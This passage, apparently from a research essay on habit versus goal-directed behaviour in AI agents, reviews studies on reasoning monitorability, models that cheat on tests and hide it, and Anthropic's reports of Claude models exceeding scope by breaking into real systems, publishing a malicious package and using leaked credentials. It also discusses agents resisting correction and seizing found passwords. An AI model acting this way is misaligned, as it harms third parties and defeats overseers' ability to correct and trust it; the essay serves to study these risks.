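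The researchers think long prompts cause this. An agent's prompt contains the task, the history and the latest observation, and is usually much longer than the reasoning. While the model wrote the action, nearly 80% of its attention went to the prompt, so training on the action mostly strengthened the direct route from prompt to action. On exam questions with short prompts, direct and reasoned answers did not agree more often as training went on.

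A network can take a goal into account without writing anything, as the Sokoban agent did when it planned internally, so a good direct action isn't necessarily a habit. To look for a habit, an overseer also has to change the task.

### Swapping the reasoning

A more direct test of influence replaces the model's reasoning with text that supports a different action. Liu, Wang and colleagues took this text from a randomly chosen prompt, cut it off at various points and then made the model act. Versions of the model from later in training kept to their direct action more often, so training had made those actions harder to change.

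This result is weaker evidence than the flat gap, because the borrowed text may have been about something unrelated. A model holding a cellphone should ignore reasoning about a tomato, and training may just have made it better at detecting the mismatch.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a cleaner comparison between acting directly and reasoning first. Their agent had to archive every unlocked log file in a small file system without touching a locked one. Occasionally, a background job switched a file's lock and announced which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. When Qwen3-8B acted directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% when it reasoned first.

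The benefit came from what the reasoning contained. In a set of saved situations, the model's own reasoning cut violations from 49% of attempts to 6%. Putting the same number of dots in its place left the rate almost unchanged from 49%, and an accurate table of the locks reduced it only to 32%.

The researchers then built 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, and swapped the reasoning within each pair. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as many as the 45 in which it moved the unlocked file. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered the outcome in at most two pairs.

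When the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. The agent seems to follow the plan in its reasoning more than the facts leading up to it, so a monitor should read the plan most closely. When a lock had switched since the start, swapped reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but barely affected the newer Qwen3.5-9B, so the result also depends on the model.

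Outdated reasoning left in the prompt can also cause mistakes. In 75 cases, the history contained a note that a file was unlocked, which was correct when written, but the job later locked the file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the note was still in its prompt, but in only 10 when the researchers had removed it. The outdated note worked much like a cached value. With the note present, fresh reasoning reduced the number of mistakes from 31 to 21.

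Reasoning also has less influence once an agent strongly favours an action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid and interrupted its reasoning with a claim that its second choice was correct. The agent always switched if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference in 9.6% of cases. An overseer who tests only uncertain decisions could therefore overestimate how much the reasoning matters in familiar ones.

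### Noticing a problem and acting anyway

A model can also describe a problem in its reasoning and still go ahead with the action. When Liu and colleagues replaced the task with "xxxx" in the simulated shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still took 960 shopping actions. In 920 of them, it wrote that the user's requirements were missing. GPT-5.4, which labelled the responses, classified all 920 actions as depending on those missing requirements.

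In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus used its own earlier action as evidence of the user's goal. After selecting grey curtains, it wrote that the user must have wanted grey, since otherwise it would not have clicked on that colour. It then bought the curtains.

In the shop, GPT-5.6-Sol acted without a task about as often as DeepSeek, but it acknowledged the problem in only 1.4% of its actions. This doesn't mean that it was less aware of the problem, because the labels record only what a model wrote, and GPT-5.6-Sol typically returned 106 characters of analysis, compared with DeepSeek's 3,056.

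An overseer could still use DeepSeek's admissions by blocking any purchase that follows one. Text can be informative even if it does not control the action. But a monitor that checked only for admissions would miss most of GPT-5.6-Sol's actions, so the absence of an admission is poor evidence that an agent knows what the user wants.

### When the decision forms

An agent may settle on an action before its text reveals the choice. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this using multiple-choice questions and two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They used a probe to read the model's internal activity, prompted the model to answer immediately, and had a second language model report whether the text so far had reached an answer.

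On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in the eventual answer stayed steady. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved together.

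The researchers scored the difference in how quickly the probe's and the text reader's accuracy changed during the reasoning, with 0 meaning that both rose at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. GPT-OSS showed a smaller drop, from 0.435 to 0.227, so difficulty alone does not guarantee that the text keeps up with the model's internal state. Smaller models also tended to reach their answers later on the same questions, presumably because the questions were harder for them.

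Some signs of hesitation in the text seem genuine. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as frequent per step in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. But their timing did not reliably match changes in the probe's confidence, so a monitor can't use them to tell when the model decided.

Agents show a similar delay. In the grid experiment, Okcu and colleagues found that the agent's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text contained an explicit commitment to a move, the preference had settled a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier. But the preference had changed six times on average before settling, so the first half of the reasoning may well have shaped it.

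The evidence is mixed on whether models make decisions before they start reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes read a model's decision to use a tool before it had written anything. When they altered the internal activity associated with that decision, they reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, a model trained to reason about whether to intervene formed most of its decision near the end of its reasoning. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports an intermediate result, in which a probe correctly predicted the agent's next move 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing.

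Early commitment doesn't establish a habit, because a model doesn't need to deliberate about a fact it can recall. It also does little harm to monitoring if the monitor reads the whole text before allowing the action and the choice eventually appears in the text. The danger is that the overseer will mistake a justification for the cause of the action and try to correct the agent by correcting its argument.

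### Reasoning that follows a familiar pattern

Reasoning can control an answer and still be habitual. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. One puzzle had a pair of permanently infertile rabbits, so the population stayed at two. A reasoning model took "permanently" to mean "temporarily" and computed the usual Fibonacci sequence for a growing population. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. A different model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

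Extended reasoning often made this worse. On the altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B was right 68% of the time without extended reasoning and 37% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73% to 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 66%. Qwen3-32B's drop remained when the researchers counted only responses that had registered the altered conditions, so misreading doesn't explain it. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

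Cutting the reasoning short was a poor remedy. A tight limit raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered competition problems from 30% to 51%, but reduced its accuracy on the original versions from 73% to 29%.

These errors resemble a habit because a familiar problem triggers a practised solution despite an instruction that rules it out. But the study did not vary how much a model had practised each solution. A model might also reasonably judge that a puzzle about infertile rabbits is more likely to be a typing error than intentional. Whatever the cause, an overseer who checks only whether the reasoning influences the answer would miss these errors, because the reasoning does influence the answer here.

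Task replacement can help locate such a fault if the overseer records what the agent does with and without reasoning. In the table, the agent is assumed to have the skill the new task requires.

| Without reasoning | After reasoning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Old action | Suitable new action | A habit that reasoning can override |
| Suitable new action | Old action | Reasoning that leads back to the familiar solution |
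| Old action | Old action | Reasoning that the agent ignores, or that follows the old pattern too |
| Suitable new action | Suitable new action | No sign of a habit |

For the third row, the overseer can supply reasoning that concludes in favor of the new action. If the agent then takes that action, its own reasoning was at fault. If it still takes the old one, the action doesn't depend on the reasoning.

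### How far a monitor can rely on the text

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why reading a model's reasoning may reveal misbehaviour. The model may need to write its reasoning down to complete the task, or it may simply tend to do so. Reading the reasoning protects much better when the model needs to write it down, because a tendency can disappear with further training.

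Most language models produce each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers in one direction. To build on a result from a late layer, the model has to write it down and read it back, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the text. Hard tasks that need such a chain are therefore easier to monitor, and the file-system experiment is a small example.

Written reasoning is less useful for checking practised actions. An agent that deletes files out of habit needs only one short command, which it can write without working anything out. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning, and that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when a model could have acted without writing it. Even on hard tasks, a model may write down only part of its reasoning, or write it in a form that people can't follow.

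They also warn that developers could lose this form of oversight by accident. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may teach it to hide what matters, and new designs might let models reason at length without writing it down. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to improve it directly. For each prompt x, they sample several pairs of reasoning z and output o, and reward each pair by

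r = (1/|o|) [log π(o | x, z) − log π̄(o | x)]

where π(o | x, z) is the probability of the output given its own reasoning, π̄(o | x) is its average probability over all the sampled pieces of reasoning, and |o| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is 0.

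A habit that ignored the reasoning would therefore score zero, but so would a sound decision that every line of reasoning supported. This means a low score alone can't identify a habit. Anwar and colleagues also penalise the model when a given piece of reasoning starts to lead to different outputs than before, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

The method was tested on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it. Before the new training, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards it caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated much less often. Rewarding longer reasoning instead, until it was about as long as the reasoning the method produced, raised detection only to 3.9%.

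The method had a smaller effect on whether reasoning drives the answer. The researchers looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In a model whose reasoning had not been degraded beforehand, the share of GPQA-Diamond responses containing such a passage rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the method may make reasoning easier to monitor without making the model depend on it much more.

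Anwar and colleagues caution that further training or deliberate evasion might undo the gains, especially as models get better at working without written reasoning. They note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can omit information when instructed to. They have not yet extended the method to agents that take many steps, for which sampling and scoring alternatives would require much more computation.

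## Deciding whether a habit makes an agent safer

An overseer who finds a habit must decide whether to remove it. A habit that persists after the agent's goal is changed makes the agent harder to correct. But if the goal is bad, the habit may keep the agent from finding new ways to pursue it. The decision depends on how likely the goal is to be bad, and on whether the habit would stay in control when the agent had a chance to do serious harm.

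### Four cases

An agent might run the servers behind a company's website. The company wants it to keep the site up, stay within a budget, and use only the access it is permitted. The agent's objective is right if it covers all three, rather than only keeping the site up. A habit has no objective of its own, so a habitual agent's objective here means the one that shaped the habit during training.

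On an ordinary day, the agent adds a server when traffic rises. It would do this in all four cases, so its everyday performance does not show what its objective is or whether it is acting from habit.

The agents behave differently when the extra traffic comes from an attack and adding servers only wastes money. A planner with the right objective looks for a way to block the attack. A planner with the wrong objective may do the same, or it may spend heavily on servers because its objective gives no weight to the budget. A habitual agent adds a server each time traffic rises, whichever objective shaped the habit.

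If the company now tells the agent to stop adding servers, a planner with the right objective complies, as long as that objective includes following the company's latest wishes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) distinguishes dynamic alignment, in which an agent's goals change as people's goals change, from static alignment, in which the goals match only for the moment. A statically aligned planner has the wrong objective as soon as the company changes its mind.

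A planner with the wrong objective may also resist correction. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes compares it to someone leading a long disarmament project who refuses a drug that would make them content with the world as it is, because taking it would defeat the project. Byrnes considers such resistance a strong default for agents that care about the distant future, but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their own desires as they get older. A habitual agent also keeps adding servers, but it doesn't scheme to avoid retraining.

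Finally, the agent comes across an administrator's password in a log file. A planner with the right objective leaves it alone, but one with the wrong objective can infer that full control of the system would help keep the site up, and may use the password even though it never did anything similar in training. A habitual agent uses it only if training has given it a habit of trying passwords it finds.

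| Agent | Familiar situation | New situation | After people correct the objective | Chance to gain power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right objective, goal-directed | Works well | Adapts | Complies, if the objective includes accepting corrections | Declines without permission |
| Right objective, habitual | Works well | Repeats a practised action that may no longer suit | Carries on until retraining | Ignores it, unless it contains a familiar cue |
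| Wrong objective, goal-directed | Usually works well | Finds new ways to pursue the wrong goal | May resist, or only appear to comply | May take it |
| Wrong objective, habitual | Usually works well | Repeats a practised action that may do harm | Carries on until retraining | Ignores it, unless it contains a familiar cue |

The two habitual rows differ much less than the two goal-directed ones. Habit limits both the damage from a wrong objective and the benefit of a right one, so it is most useful to an overseer who doubts that the objective is right.

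Some invented figures show how much doubt is enough. A planner does 100 units of harm if its objective is wrong and none if it is right. A habitual agent does 20 units if its objective is wrong and 2 if it is right, because it sometimes acts on outdated instructions. If p is the probability that the objective is wrong, the habitual agent does less harm on average when

20p + 2(1 − p) < 100p

which is true when p is above about 2.4%. If outdated habits also did 20 units of harm under the right objective, p would have to be above 20%. An overseer can rarely estimate these numbers well, but the comparison shows that a cheap habit can be worth keeping even when the objective is probably right.

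### What a habit can prevent

The main argument that habits make an agent safer is that they don't devise new strategies. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching. In the paper's account, most organisms likewise follow rules of thumb that evolution selected, whereas people also plan.

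Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that is itself an optimiser. Its objective may differ from the training objective, and they worry that it could then take extreme actions its programmers never intended. They suggest that developers might avoid this by preventing mesa-optimisers from arising, but add that the conditions that produce them are very poorly understood. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied shows that even a model-free algorithm can produce a planner.

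This argument applies only if the agent is habitual, and a long record of predictable behaviour doesn't establish that. A planner could produce the same record if it had met only familiar situations and had no reason to try anything new. Hubinger and colleagues point out that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure.

A second advantage is that an overseer can test a habit by varying its cue. If the server agent adds a machine whenever traffic passes a threshold, the overseer can learn the habit quite well from a few dozen tests around that threshold. Testing a planner means imagining every situation in which a new plan might be worthwhile. But the overseer has to know the habit's cue. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to go to doors or to red things, and only a maze with blue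 doors or other red objects would show which. They use the example to illustrate a wrong objective, but a habit can have the wrong cue in the same way.

The third argument concerns habits of refusing dangerous requests or deferring to people. An agent that reconsiders a rule each time someone challenges it may eventually find a challenge persuasive. The coding agents that Saebo and colleagues tested broke some of their rules after reading arguments against them in comments. An agent with a firm habit of refusal would refuse even if it had no good answer to the argument. Such a habit could also prevent misuse, because an agent that immediately adopts any new goal will adopt a thief's goal too.

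But refusals are not always firm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite evidence that a tiny amount of further training can remove the restraint from safety training, and that users keep finding prompts that bypass it. A request in unfamiliar wording may lack the cue that triggers refusal. An agent with a habit of deferring can also defer in the wrong setting, for example by obeying an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page.

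### Whether a capable agent would rely on habit

Some researchers expect even very capable AI systems to act on a bundle of heuristics, rules of thumb that are triggered by particular situations and compete to control behaviour. Such a system might never pursue one goal to an extreme, because each heuristic would affect behaviour only in the situations that trigger it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung offer two replies.

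Their first reply is that capable agents will plan anyway, since even model-free training can produce an agent that plans. Planning also works for a much wider range of tasks than heuristics do, so anyone building a generally capable agent should expect it to be able to plan. Once it can, it can recognise that money, access and influence would help with most goals.

This reply is persuasive about what an agent can do but less so about what it does from moment to moment, since rats and people can plan and still act from habit. But the arbitration rule that Keramati and colleagues proposed strengthens the reply, because it favours planning when a decision is unusually important, at least if the stored values are uncertain. A rare chance to gain power could be such a decision. Habit would then control the agent's routine work, where a wrong objective does little damage, and the agent would switch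 to planning when the overseer most needed it to act from habit.

Suppose that in the earlier example, habit controls 80% of what the agent does under the right objective but only 20% of the decisions that would be dangerous under the wrong one. With the wrong objective, expected harm is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 100 = 84, instead of 20. With the right objective, it is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The habitual agent is now safer than the planner only if p is above about 9%, and even then it prevents much less harm than before.

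The second reply is that heuristics can be dangerous without any planning. Training selects heuristics because they are useful, and gaining resources or control is often useful. If the server agent finished its repairs faster whenever it tried a password it had found, it could learn to try every password it finds. That habit might give it control of the company's whole network, even though it never planned to take control.

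*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes how something similar could happen in a future agent. At first, the agent gathers resources because it has worked out that they will help it be useful to people. This reasoning takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so further training gradually removes it. The agent then gathers resources even when they help nobody. Kokotajlo calls this a new goal, but if the agent gathers resources only in familiar ways and in response to familiar cues, it is a habit. Kokotajlo also suggests that an agent could generally follow its official goal but have reflex-like exceptions in particular circumstances, which an overseer could easily miss. These are scenarios, and no experiment has shown the whole process.

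Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung nevertheless concede part of the case for habits. They think systems that rely on heuristics may be less prone to extreme forms of power-seeking. They list research on AI that follows heuristics instead of planning as one possible way to reduce the risk from wrong objectives without making misuse easier, but add that nobody has yet confirmed this in complex environments.

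### How firmly training should fix what an agent wants

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed to explain human values, describes agents that fall between the habitual and goal-directed cases. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), the theory holds that values are influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. If a friend smiles at someone's joke, for example, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and the person becomes more inclined to seek out friends.

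The overview *Shard Theory* begins with a simpler case, in which a child sees a red lollipop, reaches for it and enjoys the taste. This strengthens the child's tendency to reach for visible red discs. If crying happens to bring a lollipop within reach, crying and reaching both become stronger, and crying leads to reaching. The theory calls such an influence a shard, and a shard this simple is close to a habit. A more developed shard makes a person favour plans that lead to a certain result. The person can then plan flexibly to achieve that result, much as when a habit selects a goal.

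If artificial agents work in this way, an overseer can't permanently assign an agent to one row of the table. The server agent might care about the budget, and be restrained by it, when it reads a bill but not when an alarm sounds. A correction might affect only the influences that were active when it was made, so the overseer would have to repeat it in each context that matters.

Byrnes considers how long training should keep adjusting what an agent wants. The agents are hypothetical and learn roughly as brains do, with one process that improves their knowledge of the world and another that adjusts their desires to fit a reward. If the second process runs for too long, the desires fit the reward too closely, including its mistakes. For instance, an agent rewarded for positive feedback might learn to force people to give it.

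Stopping the adjustment early leaves other problems. The agent's desires then depend on which experiences it happened to have first, and may not extend sensibly to ideas and situations it meets later. Byrnes offers no general solution, but suggests that stopping the adjustment only in certain situations may help. For example, people learn compassion from others who are physically present, and most do not unlearn it from experiences they have alone.

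An agent can still plan to satisfy a fixed desire, so a fixed desire isn't a habit. But both involve the same trade-off, because protecting a good tendency from later rewards also stops those rewards from correcting a bad one. Byrnes's suggestion could also apply to habits. Developers might want a person to review the case before an agent's habit of asking permission can change, so that the agent doesn't lose the habit just because it earns more reward by not asking.

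### Decisions that resist a legitimate instruction

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested whether an operator, meaning a business that deploys a model, can change decisions that the model brings from its earlier training. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small openly available models, act as content moderators. Each model chose whether to remove or allow 500 health claims and 500 social media posts, first with no policy and then with a more permissive or a stricter one in its prompt. The researchers defined

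inertia = 1 − (decisions that changed / decisions in conflict with the new policy)

Under the permissive policies, the models kept between 20% and 49% of their earlier decisions to remove something. Under the strict health policy, Llama kept 89.8% of its earlier decisions to allow a claim.

These figures overstate the resistance. For the strict policy, the researchers counted every earlier decision to allow a claim as a conflict, although their own labels show that the policy still allowed accurate claims. Llama correctly kept allowing 94% of those accurate claims. More worryingly, it also kept allowing 83% of the false claims and 84% of those that mixed truth and falsehood, all of which it should now have removed. Mistral kept allowing only 17% and 36%, respectively.

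The same problem affects the finding that further training sometimes made inertia worse. After training on the strict policy for social media posts, Llama changed 21% of its decisions overall, down from 48%. Most of the unchanged decisions concerned posts that were neither hateful nor offensive, which were labeled as allowed in the training data. For offensive posts, the share it changed fell only from 88% to 79%.

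Llama still clearly failed to follow a legitimate instruction when it allowed false health claims, but this may not be a habit. A small model may be unable to identify a claim as false, and the researchers did not test that separately. They also did not compare models with more and less practice at allowing such claims.

The study gives reason not to assume that resistance to change makes a model more cautious. When an operator wanted Llama to be stricter, it mostly carried on as before. When the policy became more permissive instead, Llama still removed a third of the offensive posts it had removed at first, although the new policy allowed them. Continuing to remove those posts could protect users from a careless operator or stop a legitimate one from running a forum as it wishes.

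An overseer can judge a safety habit by considering what harm it would do if the instruction it overrides were entirely reasonable. An agent that always asks before deleting files delays an authorised user by a few seconds, while one that always refuses may make a legitimate clean-up impossible. Habits of pausing or asking usually pass this test because people can still give permission afterwards. They can fail it where delay does harm. The server agent, for example, shouldn't wait for an answer before it cuts off an attacker who is copying customers' data.

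### When deliberation takes over again

A safety habit can also fail because the agent starts to think about it. Language-model agents may do what users ask largely because training has made that their usual response. But training also teaches them to reason about their work. An agent that finishes one part of a task may ask what that part was for, and trace its purpose back to the user's request. It could then ask why it should carry out the request, and find no better reason than that it usually does so.

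The agent might leave the question there, or it might try to work out what its real goals are and decide, for example, that keeping people from harm matters more than obeying them. To reach such a conclusion, it would have to imagine situations far from its training, so its earlier good behaviour would be a poor guide to what it would decide. If it had a lasting memory, it could record the conclusion and try to stop its later self from changing it.

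This may not happen, and it may not end badly if it does. Training on long tasks may teach agents to stop asking once they reach the user's request. An agent that reflects on a helpful disposition may endorse it, as people usually do with their own values. It may also decide that it has no deeper goals to discover. Direct evidence is scarce, partly because earlier models were too weak to reason coherently about their goals for long.

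An overseer can at least check whether a safety habit survives reflection. The overseer could ask the agent to explain why it follows the rule, consider objections at length and decide whether the rule applies, then put it in a situation that calls for the rule. If the agent keeps the rule when it answers quickly but drops it after reflection, the habit is least reliable in long, difficult tasks, which require the most thought. A rule supported by both habit and deliberation is safer than one supported by habit alone, provided the agent's reasons are good.

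### Persistence in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information, called a flag, on a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected.

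In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, expecting a simulated employee to install it. To open an account, it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for one. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used a password or key that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

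Some of the model's behavior looks like a habit that ignores consequences. The researchers replayed the episode from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. But when a line in its input stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked instead for a simulated place to upload the package, as a planner might.

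The researchers also suspected that the model continued partly because it had already started. They inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when it had just read the message, but in only 55% when one of its own turns followed the message and 40% when three did. Without the message, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

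Each finding fits more than one explanation. The readings below are possibilities, not Anthropic's conclusions.

| What the model did | If it acted from habit | If it was pursuing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Continued despite signs that the internet was real | The familiar exercise triggered the attack, whatever the consequences | It wanted the flag and gave little weight to harm |
| Tried many ways to open an account | Habit selected the goal, and planning found the means | It planned as usual |
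| Stopped less often when the reminder was a few turns old | Its own recent actions triggered more of the same | It took the later turns as evidence that the plan was acceptable |
| Gave up the original route after a clear statement | Deliberation overrode the habit | It changed its plan when its beliefs changed |

Anthropic identifies two behaviours in the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It doesn't attribute the incidents to habit, and it found no single root cause and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. During Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the share of episodes with milder biased reasoning fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% near the end. This decline doesn't support the idea that practice strengthened the behaviour, although Anthropic is unsure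 how closely the milder form is related to what happened in the incident.

A model's beliefs about permission can also affect its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. In replays, it took some action against the company's system about 69% of the time, and adding evidence that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to 0. An overseer who had tried only adding evidence about the company's history might have concluded that nothing would change the model's behaviour.

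A devaluation test could help distinguish habit from pursuit of the task. An experimenter could pause a replay, give the model the flag, confirm that it accepts the exercise as complete, and then let it continue. A model that had attacked only to get the flag should stop. If it kept attacking, the experimenter could compare copies with more and less training on such exercises, each with and without the record of its earlier attacks. In its replays, Anthropic changed the evidence, the instructions and the model's stated reasoning, but the assessment doesn't report a test of this kind.

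An overseer may have to act before anyone has established the cause of an agent's behavior. In another of the incidents, an internal research model began attacking other companies' systems after its own target had shut down. Researchers replayed the episode with an added instruction telling the model it could end a broken task without penalty. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of losing the target. When it first spent a long time considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The instruction therefore worked best early, whether the model was acting from habit or pursuing its task.

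The problem has also occurred when testers deliberately gave a model internet access, not only when someone connected it by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns one such evaluation, run separately by the UK AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

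## Training and running agents so that they respond when the goal changes

An overseer who wants to remove a habit can change how the agent is trained, how it is run, or both. Experiments on rats have identified several conditions that prevent or reverse habits, and researchers have tried equivalents of some of these in machines.

### Keeping rats goal-directed

When rats learn two actions for two different foods, as in Kosaki and Dickinson's experiment, they often stay goal-directed even after long practice. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites a classic study of this kind as one of many in which extensive training did not produce habits.

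However, giving animals two actions that earn different foods does not always keep their behavior goal-directed. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats had two levers that produced different foods, but only one lever was available at a time. Their pressing remained sensitive to devaluation when food became available every 90 seconds on average, but not when it became available every 15 seconds. The faster schedule also gave the rats more food in total, which may have contributed. Keramati and colleagues' rule predicts an effect of this kind, because an animal that takes time to plan misses more reward when rewards come quickly.

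Uncertainty about the reward can also prevent a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing. The rats were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can produce a habit when the lever works throughout the session. About half of the tones had ended without food. When the researchers made sure that rats could earn food during every tone, a habit formed after the same number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to an action once its reward is certain. But when the cue was a lever entering the cage, habits formed whether or not the reward was certain.

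### Restoring goal-directed control after a habit has formed

Bouton and colleagues also found that a surprise could reverse a habit. They trained rats until devaluation no longer affected their lever pressing, then, for some of them, switched the food the lever produced for a single session, from grain to sugar pellets or from sugar pellets to grain. When the researchers then devalued the original food, those rats pressed less. In another experiment, feeding rats an unrelated food in their home cages for half an hour just before the test had the same effect.

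A change of place can also make animals respond to a change in the food's value after a habit has formed. Rats practised pressing for food briefly in one box and then at length in a second, which looked, smelled and felt different. Devaluing the food reduced their pressing in the first box but not in the second. In a related experiment, it also reduced pressing in a third box where the rats had never practised. Bouton concludes that habit suppresses an animal's knowledge of outcomes without erasing it. This conclusion agrees with the experiments that temporarily silenced parts of the brain, but conflicts with the assumption in Perez and Dickinson's model that the knowledge disappears.

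The habit also survives the change of place. In another experiment, rats with a habit stopped pressing in a second box because pressing never produced food there. When they returned to the original box, they started again, and devaluation still had no effect. If artificial agents behave similarly, an overseer who tests an agent only in an unfamiliar setting could conclude that it has no habit, and then see the habit appear in ordinary use.

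Direct experience of the bad outcome also changes behaviour quickly. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that long-trained rats ignore devaluation only while the lever produces nothing. If pressing delivers the devalued food, they stop about as fast as rats with less training. An agent with fixed weights could do the same only by adapting to results in its input, as Wang and colleagues' network did.

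| What protects or restores goal-directed control in rats | Nearest equivalent for a machine | Evidence in machines |
|---|---|---|
| Several actions with different outcomes | Several goals in the same situation | Tested, and it helps |
| An uncertain reward | A familiar routine that sometimes fails in training | No direct test yet |
| A surprising reward | An unexpected result just before the goal changes | No direct test yet |
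| A new place | Altered surroundings or a fresh conversation | Partial: agents imitate their own earlier responses less when the record of them is shorter |

Langosco and colleagues' remedy of varying the coin's position is a simple example of the first row. Variety across situations seems to help less than variety within each one. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on household tasks, science experiments and shopping together, its action persistence still rose in all three. Compared with training on each environment separately, joint training roughly halved the final persistence on household tasks but made little difference in the other two.

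### Scoring the same response under a different task

Liu and colleagues then designed a training method that varies the task within a situation and needs no new demonstrations. They call it Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL). Negative log-likelihood measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. Training on demonstrations reduces this number for the recorded responses, whether or not the model uses the task to predict them. TPNLL adds a penalty if the model starts to rely on the task less than it did originally:

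1. Take a recorded response, including both its reasoning and its action, and calculate its average negative log-likelihood per token under the original task. Call this L_original.
2. Replace the task with a similar one, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and score the same response again. Call this L_replaced.
3. Divide the second score by the first to get the ratio ρ = L_replaced / L_original. A ratio above 1 means that the model finds the response less likely under the replacement task.
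4. Calculate the same ratio, ρ₀, using a frozen copy of the model from the start of training.
5. Train the model to minimise

loss = ordinary loss + 0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

where the penalty is an average over the examples in each update.

Suppose that at the start of training a response scores 2.0 under the original task and 2.4 under the replacement, so ρ₀, the ratio of the second score to the first, is 1.2. Later the scores are 0.5 and 0.55. The model now predicts the response much better, but the ratio has fallen to 1.1, so the penalty is 0.3 × (log 1.2 − log 1.1), or about 0.026. If the second score were 0.65, the ratio would be 1.3 and there would be no penalty.

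The method therefore aims to preserve a model's existing sensitivity to the task. It never shows the model the right action for the replacement task, so it can't teach a skill the model lacks.

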